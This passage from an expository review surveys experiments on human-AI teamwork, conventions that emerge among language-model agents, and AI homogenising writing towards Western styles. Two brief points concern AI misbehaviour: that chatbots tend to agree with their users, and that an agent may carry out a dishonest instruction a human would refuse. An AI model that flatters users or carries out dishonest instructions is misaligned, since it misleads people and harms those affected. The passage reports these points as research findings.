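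People working with an agent each submitted 50% more advertisements than people in human pairs, though a human pair still submitted more in total. The individual gain could have come from the agent's help or from not needing a partner's agreement, since both members of a human pair had to confirm every advertisement. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so the result does not show that an agent is the better partner.

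Ju and Aral asked 1,168 other people to rate the advertisements on a seven-point scale. Text from the human-AI teams scored 0.32 points higher than text from the human pairs, but the human pairs' images scored 0.14 points higher. The human-AI teams' text also varied less from one advertisement to the next.

The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times and drew 7,546 clicks, fewer than two per thousand appearances. They found no overall difference between the two kinds of team in click rate, cost per click or the time people spent reading the report. Each extra point in the text ratings brought about 3.5% more clicks, but the human-AI teams led by only a third of a point, so their better text raised the click rate by about 1%. Better images may have lowered the cost per click, but the evidence is weak.

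*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell’Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that did include people who worked alone. In it, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day on real product problems from their own business units, either alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist. Some individuals and some pairs had a chat tool built on GPT-4. Unlike the agent on Pairit, this tool responded only when someone prompted it.

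Expert judges scored the proposals without knowing who had written them. Compared with people who worked alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with a chatbot therefore did about as well as two people without one, and adding a second person to work with the chatbot barely raised the average score. A second person may still help produce outstanding work. About 15% of pairs with AI reached the top tenth of all proposals, compared with about 8% of individuals with AI, though this difference falls just short of statistical significance.

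AI also broadened the kinds of solutions individuals proposed. Among people working alone without AI, technical staff tended to suggest technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but the two groups' proposals were about equally technical when they used AI.

Procter & Gamble had a stake in the research. Four of the authors work there, and the company gave money to Harvard Business School, where several others are based. The authors say they kept full intellectual independence.

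People with AI were worse at judging their own ideas. Each individual or pair came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, and participants with AI about 37% of the time. Picking at random would have given 20%. Dell’Acqua and colleagues suggest this is because chatbots tend to agree with their users, and because people may find it harder to criticise ideas they did not fully work out themselves. The chosen ideas were still better with AI, because all five were better.

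This fits a wider pattern that Yasseri and colleagues take from a 2024 analysis of many experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Combining the two tended to improve content creation and worsen decision-making.

### Talk and delegation

Participants on Pairit who worked with an agent sent 56% more messages and made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves than those who worked with a person. They left 58% of the writing to the agent, compared with an average of 50% left to a human partner, which is true by definition. Partners in human pairs apologised for a coffee break or debated whether blue or green would look better, while people with an agent told it what picture to make or which part to work on.

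The kind of talk associated with good results also differed between human pairs and pairs with an agent. In human pairs, people who devoted more of their messages to personal matters submitted more advertisements, while those who kept to the task submitted fewer and got lower ratings. When people worked with an agent, task talk was associated with better text and images, and personal talk with worse. Ju and Aral suggest that rapport helps two people coordinate without spelling everything out, and that people don't need to build rapport with an agent.

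This reversal is weak for the number of advertisements. The researchers estimate that someone in a human pair who talked only about the task would submit about four fewer advertisements than someone who never discussed it, but that someone working with an agent would submit only about half an advertisement more.

These are all correlations, because Ju and Aral randomized the partners but not the conversations. People who are comfortable with AI may both give clear instructions and write better advertisements. If so, telling others to drop the small talk would not help them.

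People seem to have tried the agent out before relying on it. Within a few minutes of people praising its work, the agent's share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points, while praise had no significant effect on how human pairs divided the work. People who delegated more produced better text but not significantly better images, and their text was more like everyone else's.

### Why people treat AI members differently

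People's expectations of a partner depend on whether it is labelled as human or AI, and without a label they sometimes decide for themselves which it is. Ju and Aral did not tell participants until the end what their partner was. Of those paired with an AI agent, 94.5% recognised it as AI, but only 57.4% of those with a human partner were confident that it was a person. In human pairs, people who suspected their partner was an AI sent about five fewer messages than people who did not. The suspicion may have discouraged them from chatting, or people who chatted less may have had less chance to find out that their partner was human.

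Labels can also lead people to apply prejudices about human groups to AI. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which teams worked under managers presented as human or AI, and as male, female or neither. Participants who did not receive an award judged the female AI managers especially harshly.

Yasseri and colleagues note that people often expect an artificial partner to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return. They add that some studies find people more willing to exploit such a partner and less guilty afterwards. This weaker sense of obligation could also explain why the 2019 bot's good behaviour brought it so little benefit once people knew it was a bot.

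The same lack of obligation makes delegation easier. Asking a colleague to do a dull task uses up goodwill and may mean returning the favour later, but asking an agent does neither. This is convenient when the agent does the task well, but a problem when the task is dishonest, because a machine may carry out an instruction that a human go-between would refuse, as Yasseri and colleagues observe.

AI may also reduce how much the human members deal with each other. The clearest evidence comes from the driving experiments, where people with automatic steering had little to discuss and rarely sent even a two-word message. At Procter & Gamble, the proposals of pairs without AI tended to be either technical or commercial, probably because one partner dominated. Pairs with AI produced a more even mix. That could benefit the quieter partner, but *The Cybernetic Teammate* warns that some disagreement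 leads people to explore a problem more deeply, so a team that disagrees less may do worse in the long run.

### Teams that last

None of these experiments lasted longer than a day. The public goods study took participants 17 minutes on average, and most of the pairs at Procter & Gamble had not worked together before. Colleagues who share an agent for a year will learn where it fails, develop habits and perhaps a vocabulary for working with it, and remember who did the work.

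Some of the benefits may fade. Procter & Gamble's staff reported a larger rise in enthusiasm, energy and excitement after working with AI than without it, but the researchers asked them on the same day, when the tool may still have been a novelty. Some harms could take time to appear. Personal talk that doesn't improve an advertisement within 40 minutes might build the trust a team needs when a project goes wrong months later. Ju and Aral warn that people who rely on AI may lose skill at the tasks AI does badly.

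Both team experiments took place in 2024 with models that are now several generations old, so newer agents may not share the weakness with images. How people talk to an agent and what they feel they owe it may change more slowly, but the experiments were too short to show whether they do.

It is also unclear whether people carry habits they learn with AI into their dealings with each other. Yasseri and colleagues discuss a 2026 proposal that they do, known as *norm leakage*. They judge that the evidence does not yet show how long such effects last or how common they are, and call for studies that follow people who work repeatedly with AI to see how they later treat their human colleagues.

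## Who sets a group's words and customs when some members are AI?

Colleagues who work together for months develop their own names for things. One team calls its weekly meeting "the huddle" and another calls it "the sync", and either word would do. Each name is a *convention*, a shared way of speaking or acting that people follow because they expect each other to. Conventions usually arise without anyone deciding on them. When some colleagues are AI agents, the group's words may come from them.

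### How a shared name arises without a leader

The *naming game* is a simple model of how a population comes to agree on what to call an object. Baronchelli (2017) describes its rules in *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game*. Every player starts with an empty list of words. At each step, a speaker and a hearer are chosen at random. The speaker says a random word from their list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer doesn't have the word, they add it to their list. If they do have it, both players delete all their other words.

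Suppose four people need a name for an odd sculpture in their office. The table shows everyone's list after each step.

| Step | Speaker and hearer | Word | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana to Ben | kite (new) | kite | kite | – | – |
| 2 | Cleo to Dan | boat (new) | kite | kite | boat | boat |
| 3 | Ben to Cleo | kite | kite | kite | boat, kite | boat |
| 4 | Cleo to Ana | kite | kite | kite | kite | boat |
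| 5 | Ana to Dan | kite | kite | kite | kite | boat, kite |
| 6 | Dan to Ben | kite | kite | kite | kite | kite |

At step 4, Cleo could just as easily have said "boat". Ana would then have added it to her list, and the players might have settled on it. They always end up with a single word, but which one depends on chance.

In a large population, the players invent on average one word for every two players. These words spread for a long time while most exchanges still fail, and then one word takes over quickly. Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues introduced this version of the game in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* and found that the takeover is more sudden in larger populations. The number of exchanges needed grows roughly as *N*^1.5 for *N* players, so doubling the population requires about 2.8 times as many exchanges, or 1.4 times as many per player.

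### Populations of language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play a version of this game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025. In most runs, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs, and both partners simultaneously picked a letter from a list of ten. Each partner gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's context contained its last five exchanges and described a game between two players, without mentioning a wider population.

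All four models the researchers tried settled on a shared letter, three of them by the fifteenth round. Populations of 200 also reached agreement.

Some of the ten letters won far more often than others, though chance alone would have made them win about equally often. One possible cause is that individual agents already favour those letters. When the researchers offered the whole alphabet, populations settled on "A" because nearly every agent chose it at the start. But with the ten-letter list, which left out "A", agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 showed no significant preference in their first choice, yet their populations still favoured particular letters. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a *collective bias*.

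They traced its origin in a game with only two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time. After one exchange, it nearly always repeated its letter if it had matched and switched if it had not, and its choices were still balanced overall.

The imbalance appeared at the third exchange. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, agents chose M 56.3% of the time. Agents then encountered M more often in successful exchanges, which made them even more likely to use it. Testing one agent without any history would not have revealed this imbalance.

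The same researchers and a fourth colleague later varied the population size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026). They recorded how likely each of four models was to pick either of two words after each of the 1,365 possible histories of up to five exchanges. This let them simulate thousands of agents without running the model each time.

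The experiments used eleven pairs of socially loaded words. With "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly identical tendencies, but populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" while those of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". Interaction could also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay".

Larger populations were also more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 59.9% of the time among three agents, 72.0% among ten, 98.1% among 100 and practically always among 1,000. A developer who tests ten agents could therefore see a mild preference and not realise that a thousand would almost always settle on the same word. The agents used the words only to match a partner's choice, so the results do not show how they would treat the people these words describe.

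### What a stubborn minority can do

Once everyone uses a word, nobody gains by being the only one to change. A *committed minority*, whose members keep using a different word whatever others do, can still overturn the convention if it is large enough. In the basic naming game with two words, the minority must be about 10% of the population, according to Baronchelli's review *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017).

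Among people, the best-known figure for the share of a group needed to change a social convention is 25%. It comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), which studied ten groups of 20 people. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, the researchers paid each group to agree on a name, then had confederates push for another.

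Flint Ashery and colleagues found no single threshold for language models. The share of committed agents needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the agents were promoting. The 2% figure was one agent in a population of 48. Replacing a letter that the population tended to favour took more agents than replacing one it didn't. Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

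Dolan (2026) describes a follow-up simulation in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* in which a few stubborn agents moved a population to an opinion that its members would not have favoured individually. The population kept that opinion after the researchers removed the stubborn agents.

### Do the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that these conventions arise spontaneously. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, they note that the naming game has a large scientific literature, which was probably in the models' training data. They gave 14 models the rules of the experiment and asked what these resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a choice that has worked. Fewer correctly predicted that the whole population would converge. The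 agents might therefore be reproducing material about such games from their training data.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked the models whether they were playing against one player or a population, and every response was "one player". Advice for two players would not produce agreement among 24, because pairs that kept the first letter they matched on would settle on different letters.

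The reply is more convincing on bias and tipping points. Knowing the literature could explain why an agent repeats a successful letter, but not why Llama 3.1 populations drop a letter that everyone already uses. Barrie and Törnberg's point matters more for researchers who use models as stand-ins for people. Agents working in real groups were trained on the same literature, and their behaviour has the same effects whether or not it comes from that training. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*. Older simulated agents started as blank slates, but language models enter a group with extensive knowledge and social assumptions, so researchers have to study that knowledge together with the agents' interactions.

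### A thousand agents and two letters

*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, August 2026) reported on a much larger group. The story is based on *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, which De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) first released as a preprint and *Science Advances* published in 2026.

Half the agents began with the opinion "k" and half with "z", two meaningless labels. At each step, one agent received a list of all the others and their opinions, and had to reply with the opinion it supported. The agents had no memory, no reward for agreeing, and no instruction to follow the majority.

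Most of the ten models followed it anyway. If *N*₊ agents hold one opinion and *N*₋ the other, the group's lean is *m* = (*N*₊ − *N*₋)/*N*. The chance that an agent picks the first opinion is close to

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number *β*, which the researchers call the *majority force*, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. Suppose 30 of 50 agents hold the first opinion, so that *m* is 0.2. An agent with a *β* of 0 ignores the others and picks the first opinion half the time. With a *β* of 1 it does so about 60% of the time, and with a *β* of 3 about 77%.

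Physicists use the same equation for magnets, whose atoms tend to align. The group stays split when *β* is below 1 and leans to one side when it is above 1. It reaches full agreement in a reasonable time only if *β* exceeds roughly half the natural logarithm of *N*, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, *β* also fell as the group grew, so each had a size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues put the limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size they tried. The evidence for the largest groups is thin, since they measured how long 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents take to agree from a single run.

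The researchers compare these limits with the 150 to 300 people in a typical informal human group, and suggest that coordination depends on cognitive ability in both cases. The comparison is loose, because people in such groups maintain relationships, while the agents only read a list of letters. A re-analysis, *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), offers a simpler explanation of the limits. A three-to-one majority swayed the models equally well at every group size, and only narrow majorities became harder to detect as the list grew. But De Marzo and colleagues found that the models counted about equally well in simple tests, whatever the length of the list. Perhaps a model can count a list when asked to, but counts less accurately when choosing which opinion to support.

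If long lists cause the limit, it should not apply when agents meet in pairs. In the naming game, for example, each agent sees only its own recent exchanges, no matter how large the group is.

### Forty rounds with one shape

Groups made up of copies of one model are still unusual outside the laboratory. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people and AI agents in the same groups and had them write whole sentences instead of choosing letters.

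In each group, 24 players described the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces, for 40 rounds. An online platform paired them at random each round. Partners each wrote one English sentence without seeing the other's, then saw both sentences and a similarity score. Software calculated the score by converting each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning and comparing the two lists. Higher scores earned people more money, up to 100 yuan in total. People knew that any partner might be an AI, but not whether there were any AI players or how many.

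The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model that handles images as well as text. Chen and colleagues measured *consensus strength* as the average similarity between all pairs of descriptions in the last round.

| AI share | People | Agents | Consensus strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.751 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.534 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.594 |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 |

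The group with three agents agreed 8.0% more strongly than the group of people alone. Agreement was 23.1% weaker with eight agents and 14.5% weaker with twelve, but it was strong again when agents outnumbered people three to one.

To find out who had adapted to whom, the researchers measured how far each player moved towards the other side's opening descriptions. In groups with three agents, the agents moved 0.822 towards the people and the people moved 0.575 towards the agents, but the difference was not significant with so few agents. In all the groups with more agents, people moved significantly further than agents did. The groups with the lowest and highest AI shares agreed about equally well, but the first settled on something close to the people's descriptions and the second on something close to the agents'.

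### From "rabbit" to "triangle"

The two groups ended with very different descriptions. The group with three agents typically used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 used "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical".

Chen and colleagues had another language model rate the descriptions from 0 to 1. The score for comparing the figure to something in the real world was 0.802 in the group with three agents and 0.050 in the group with 18. The score for describing the figure as a whole, instead of listing its parts, fell from 0.685 to 0.353, and the score for describing an action fell from 0.385 to zero. Ratings from two other models showed the same pattern. The agents' descriptions also contained very slightly fewer ideas per ten words.

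Chen and colleagues argue that descriptions like "triangle" make a worse convention. They cite earlier research which found that people remember concrete words better and that a short label for the whole figure is more efficient than a list of parts. They also argue that newcomers would find the agents' descriptions harder to adopt. This is plausible, but no newcomers joined these groups, so the study didn't test it.

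The agents had an advantage before the game began, because copies of one model tend to describe a figure in similar terms, while two people may see different animals in it. In the first round, the agents' sentences were far more alike than the people's, so a person who met several agents in turn kept seeing much the same description.

The agents also changed less as the game went on. In the first 20 rounds, people borrowed more from their partners than agents did. In the last 20, both borrowed less and repeated themselves more, but the change was more than twice as large for people. Nobody had told the agents to resist change, so they were not a committed minority in the usual sense. Eight of them could still have a similar effect, because their descriptions were similar at the start and changed little. The people in that group also shared habits of their own. The middle groups probably agreed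 least because they had two competing ways of describing the figure, neither common enough to take over.

The agents influenced words before ideas. Chen and colleagues checked who first used the words that lasted to the end, and gave the agents a score of 60.7% in the group where agents made up a third of the players. The score adjusts for the number of players on each side, so 50% would mean that agents and people contributed equally per head. A similar score for the underlying ideas was much lower in that group but reached 100% in the group with 18 agents.

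### Changing the agents

Chen and colleagues tested this explanation with three more groups, each with 16 people and eight agents. In one group, they instructed the agents to imitate their partners. Consensus strength did not change significantly from 0.534, but the agents' influence on ideas, relative to their influence on words, fell by 43%.

In another, they told the agents to keep their own wording. This made consensus 9.6% weaker but more than doubled the agents' relative influence on the ideas the group talked about.

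The third group, which had a weaker model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reached a consensus strength of 0.725, well above the 0.534 with the stronger model. Chen and colleagues explain that the weaker model could not keep its descriptions consistent from round to round, so it had little influence and the people converged among themselves. This can be only part of the explanation, because more than half of the pairs in the group included an agent, and the score could not have been that high unless the agents had also ended up fairly close to the people or to each other. The weaker agents may have been easier to influence.

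### What the people thought

People who had played with 18 agents adopted the group's final description as a convention, but after the game they agreed with it less than people who had played with three agents did.

The researchers also showed each person nine of their own exchanges and asked whether the partner had been human or AI, and how willing they would be to adopt the partner's sentence. People were 0.46 points less willing on a five-point scale when they thought the partner was an AI, controlling for how similar the two sentences were and how close the partner's was to the group's average. They were more willing to adopt sentences closer to that average.

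This fits the finding that people cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a bot. But in the game, their reluctance did not preserve the human descriptions once there were many agents. The more agents a group has, the closer its average is to the agents' descriptions, so a person who wants to fit in ends up copying them. The reluctance even reversed in the group with 18 agents, but that result depends on six people.

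### One group for each AI share

Chen and colleagues appear to have run each condition once. Their experiment had 127 people in eight conditions, and the number of people in each condition equals one group of 24 minus its agents.

This is a serious weakness, because chance plays a large part in how a convention forms. In the naming game, one random choice by Cleo could have led the same four people to a different word. Two groups of 24 people with no agents might also end with quite different levels of agreement, and a study can't measure that variation with only one group.

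The statistical tests do not solve this problem, because they treat the members of a group as independent. Each player's score is their average similarity to the other 23, so one person with a catchy description can change everybody's score. The very small *p*-values therefore show that these particular groups differed, but not that the AI share caused the difference, because there is effectively only one observation per share. The researchers also adjusted the scores for each player's usual level of similarity. This leaves a group's average unchanged but reduces the variation among its members, which could make the differences look even more certain. The analysis of people's willingness to adopt a sentence has a similar flaw, because it treats 495 ratings from 55 people as separate observations.

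The rise in consensus with three agents is the weakest finding, because it rests on a modest difference between two groups. The drop in the middle has more support, from four separate groups. It appeared with eight agents and with twelve, and the groups with imitative and stubborn agents did no better, or only slightly better, than the ordinary group of eight. However, the only comparison without agents is a single group of people. The agents' similar starting points are the most secure finding, because the players wrote their first descriptions before they could influence each other. The change from "rabbit" to "triangle" is also too large to dismiss easily, even with only one group on each side of the comparison.

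Every group described the same figure. Chen and colleagues chose it from figures that Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the agents' own model, described with moderate variation. If the model had described the figure in many different ways, the agents would have started further apart and might have had less influence. If the groups had described a photograph of a real rabbit instead, people and agents would presumably have used the same word from the start.

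The players were students at Chinese universities who wrote in English. It was probably a second language for most of them, which may have made them more likely to borrow a fluent partner's phrasing. Both models came from one family and were well behind the best models available when the paper appeared. Newer models might adapt to people better, or stick to their own descriptions more consistently. These changes would have opposite effects, so the AI share at which agents take over could be higher or lower today.

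Real groups also differ from the experiment in who talks to whom. Everyone in the experiment was equally likely to meet everyone else, but in an office a manager's word for something may spread faster than anyone else's. Still, a real group can easily reach a high share of AI members. If each of eight colleagues adds a personal assistant to a shared chat, half the members are AI, and if the assistants run on the same model, they start with much the same vocabulary.

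## Does AI carry the habits of one culture into others?

In the tangram game, copies of one model brought much the same descriptions into a group of 24. A popular assistant may have a similar effect on millions of people who never meet. Researchers have two separate worries about this. One is *homogenisation*, where people who use AI produce more similar work. The other is *cultural bias*, where AI draws people's work towards the norms of one culture, usually that of the United States.

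AI can make writing more uniform without spreading one culture's habits, and the reverse can also happen. If a chatbot led novelists everywhere to write about lighthouses, their novels would become more alike but no more American. If an email assistant led Japanese staff to refuse requests as directly as Americans do, it would spread an American norm even if their emails stayed as varied as before.

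### Where the sameness could come from

Cultural bias can start with the training data. A model tends to continue a text the way similar texts in its training data most often continued. If Americans wrote a large share of those texts, the model will probably give an American ending to a sentence with no clues about its writer.

Developers then tune the model towards answers that people prefer, which can cause homogenisation. Suppose 70% of raters like a happy ending and 30% a sad one. A model rewarded for each approved story does best by always writing a happy ending, so sad endings disappear. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) links this stage of training to narrower themes, emotions and style in models' fiction. According to *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on the variety of models' output, people who used a tuned model wrote less varied essays than people who used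 an untuned one.

A model's cultural habits affect human writing only if people accept its suggestions. If they do, and developers train new models on the resulting text, those habits could grow stronger with each generation of models.

### Better stories that resemble each other

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had 293 people write an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, some could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Those by writers with access to up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than those by writers who worked alone. Usefulness included whether a publisher might turn the story into a book. Writers who did poorly on a creativity test gained the most, and those who did well hardly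 gained at all.

The researchers then measured how similar the stories were to each other, using *embeddings*, lists of numbers like those used to score the tangram descriptions. On a scale of 0 to 100, access to one AI-generated idea made a story 0.87 points more similar to the average of the others in its group. That increase is 10.7% of the 8.1-point range of scores among unaided writers. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better with AI while readers get a narrower choice of stories.

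Later experiments have mostly had similar results. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small homogenising effect that was stronger when the task limited the range of sensible answers. A conference version, *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of 0.334 standard deviations.

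A small effect can grow as more people adopt the same tool. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for this. Suppose a share *x* of a population uses AI. Let *H* be the average difference between two unaided texts, *A* the average difference between two AI-assisted texts, and *M* the average difference between one of each. The average difference between any two texts is then

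*D*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)²*H* + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*M* + *x*²*A*.

For example, if *H* and *M* are both 0.6 and *A* is 0.4, diversity falls from 0.6 to 0.55 when half the population uses AI, and to 0.4 when everyone does. Three quarters of the loss occurs as the second half of the population adopts AI, so a survey of early adoption could easily miss the problem.

Nguyen and colleagues tested several ways of working with AI on short stories and on hypotheses about odd events, such as stars vanishing one by one. Diversity fell most when people copied the AI's answer. It fell less when a person wrote the draft or finished the AI's draft. The loss was also smaller when people worked through ideas with the AI in smaller steps, and when a mixture of models and personas was used.

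*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) found that the stage at which people use AI also matters. In an experiment, native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors, which became more alike when AI supplied the ideas. When people thought of their own metaphors and AI only helped explain them, the metaphors stayed about as varied as those written without AI, although the explanations became more similar in style.

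Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, found a similar split between expression and ideas in computer code. Entries to contests on Kaggle, a site for data scientists, have become more alike in wording since 2019, but Burtch found no evidence that contestants' approaches to the problems had converged. More contestants now use 42, a programmers' joke from a comic novel, as the starting value for random numbers, a habit that language models seem to have reinforced.

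Researchers disagree about how far better instructions can restore variety. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), giving the model an individual author's biography for each text reduced the average similarity of its fiction from 0.682 to 0.580. The AI texts were more varied within each genre than the human ones. But when Dong and Yakura gave three models their participants' backgrounds, the best one reached only 75.3% of the diversity of people writing without AI. A metaphor on a set topic leaves less room for variety than a piece of fiction, which may explain part of the difference.

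### A false alarm on Reddit

Homogenisation is harder to show outside experiments. Fengming Liu reported that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while progressives' comments changed much less. Liu later withdrew this finding in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026).

The embeddings in the original study made longer texts look more alike. Conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, which made them seem increasingly varied. This apparent trend ended when the comments stopped getting shorter, and its end looked like an effect of ChatGPT.

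Liu and Shu (*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, 2026) tested this by replacing every comment with a random one of similar length. This removed any real pattern in what people wrote, but 81% of the supposed difference between the two groups remained. Two technical sites on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange seemed to become more uniform after ChatGPT only because their answers had grown longer.

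Liu and Shu also looked at 31 other studies that used embeddings to measure homogenisation. They judged half of the 12 studies that compared different periods to be at risk of similar errors. Experiments that compare people with and without AI at the same time are less prone to these errors. Doshi and Hauser's effect held with three kinds of embedding, including the one that had failed on Reddit.

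One common correction reversed the effect. It subtracts the average text from every story and then rescales what is left to a standard length, which exaggerates small differences between typical stories. Liu and Shu reasonably attribute the reversal to the correction, because the effect still appeared in a measure without the rescaling.

### From chatbots into speech

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied podcasts because people in unscripted conversation have to find their own words, whereas writers can paste in a chatbot's without adopting them. The current version covers 824,634 episodes of mostly spontaneous talk, up to April 2026.

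They compared words that ChatGPT favours with a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than the control predicted. The rise was about 32% in education and 31% in business, but use fell slightly in sports. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common.

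Use of "delve" then fell to 15% below the expected level in science and technology and 30% below it in business. By then people recognised the word as a sign of AI writing, and newer models used it less. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common than expected.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two words for each thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 people had noticed anything about its vocabulary. The effect was about as large as in studies of people talking to each other, so a chatbot may influence a person's word choice no more than a human partner does, though it talks to far more people.

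These results are evidence of homogenisation but reveal little about cultural bias, since everyone spoke English and "delve" is not a particularly American word. They also bear on *model collapse*, the loss of variety that results from training new models on old models' output. Some researchers hoped that fresh human language would limit it, but Yakura and colleagues warn that human language is no longer independent of the models. Still, the history of "delve" suggests that this feedback between people and models can correct itself, at least for a word that people learn to notice.

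### Pizza, Christmas and an email to the boss

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested AI writing suggestions for cultural bias. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to write a request to their boss for two weeks' leave. About half wrote without AI suggestions. The others saw GPT-4o suggestions of up to ten words, which they could accept by pressing a key.

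The model's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival always Christmas. Many Indian writers chose something else. Three of the 36 Indians writing with AI wrote about sushi, compared with none of the 24 writing without it. About 14% of those with AI and 12.5% of those without it chose Christmas, which is no real difference.

The suggestions more clearly influenced how people described their own culture. One Indian participant writing without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, while another using AI described a time "filled with happiness and warmth". Suggestions made up about half of the text in Indians' AI-assisted essays and 42% in Americans'.

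The average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. A program that guessed the writer's country was right for 90.6% of essays written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. The essays were of similar length, so the error in the Reddit study probably doesn't explain these changes.

But similarity alone doesn't show which group moved towards the other. To find out, Agarwal and colleagues compared the AI-assisted essays from each country with the unaided essays from the other. AI brought Indian writing closer to unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing closer to unaided Indian writing by 0.12. Both effects are small, and the researchers did not report a test of the difference between them. They also treated thousands of pairs of essays as independent although only 118 people wrote them, which makes the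 results look more certain than they are. Perhaps both groups were moving towards a bland style between the two that is nearer to American writing.

A more recent experiment shows that the influence can go in either direction. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each write three emails to a supervisor in their own language: one alone, one with a direct AI draft, and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft with phrases such as "I apologize for this selfish request". The researchers counted polite requests, apologies and other signs of indirectness per 100 words.

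Without AI, the Japanese emails contained more of these signs than the American ones. The direct draft lowered the count in Japanese participants' emails by 3.70, and the apologetic draft raised it in Americans' emails by 4.90. Drafts that matched the writer's culture changed the count by only 0.23 for Japanese participants and 0.53 for Americans.

Sakai and colleagues conclude that mismatched drafts have more influence, but their experiment mainly shows how little people edit. On average, between 87% and 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. An email that keeps so much of the draft will end up close to its style, so a writer who started far from that style will appear to have moved further, even if mismatched drafts have no more influence than others.

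The study also doesn't show how ordinary assistants change Japanese or American email, because the researchers chose the drafts for their strongly contrasting styles. They analysed only people who had asked for both drafts, which 96.6% of the Japanese but 64.0% of the Americans did.

### Can one model fit in everywhere?

People act differently among friends than at work, and customs for both vary between countries. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) examines what this means for AI, since a model that does many tasks has to behave appropriately in all these settings.

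Models can adapt when the context indicates a culture. While preparing their drafts, Sakai and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all wrote much more indirectly when asked in Japanese than in English. In the Indian experiment, GPT-4o made Indian suggestions once the writer had typed something that pointed to India.

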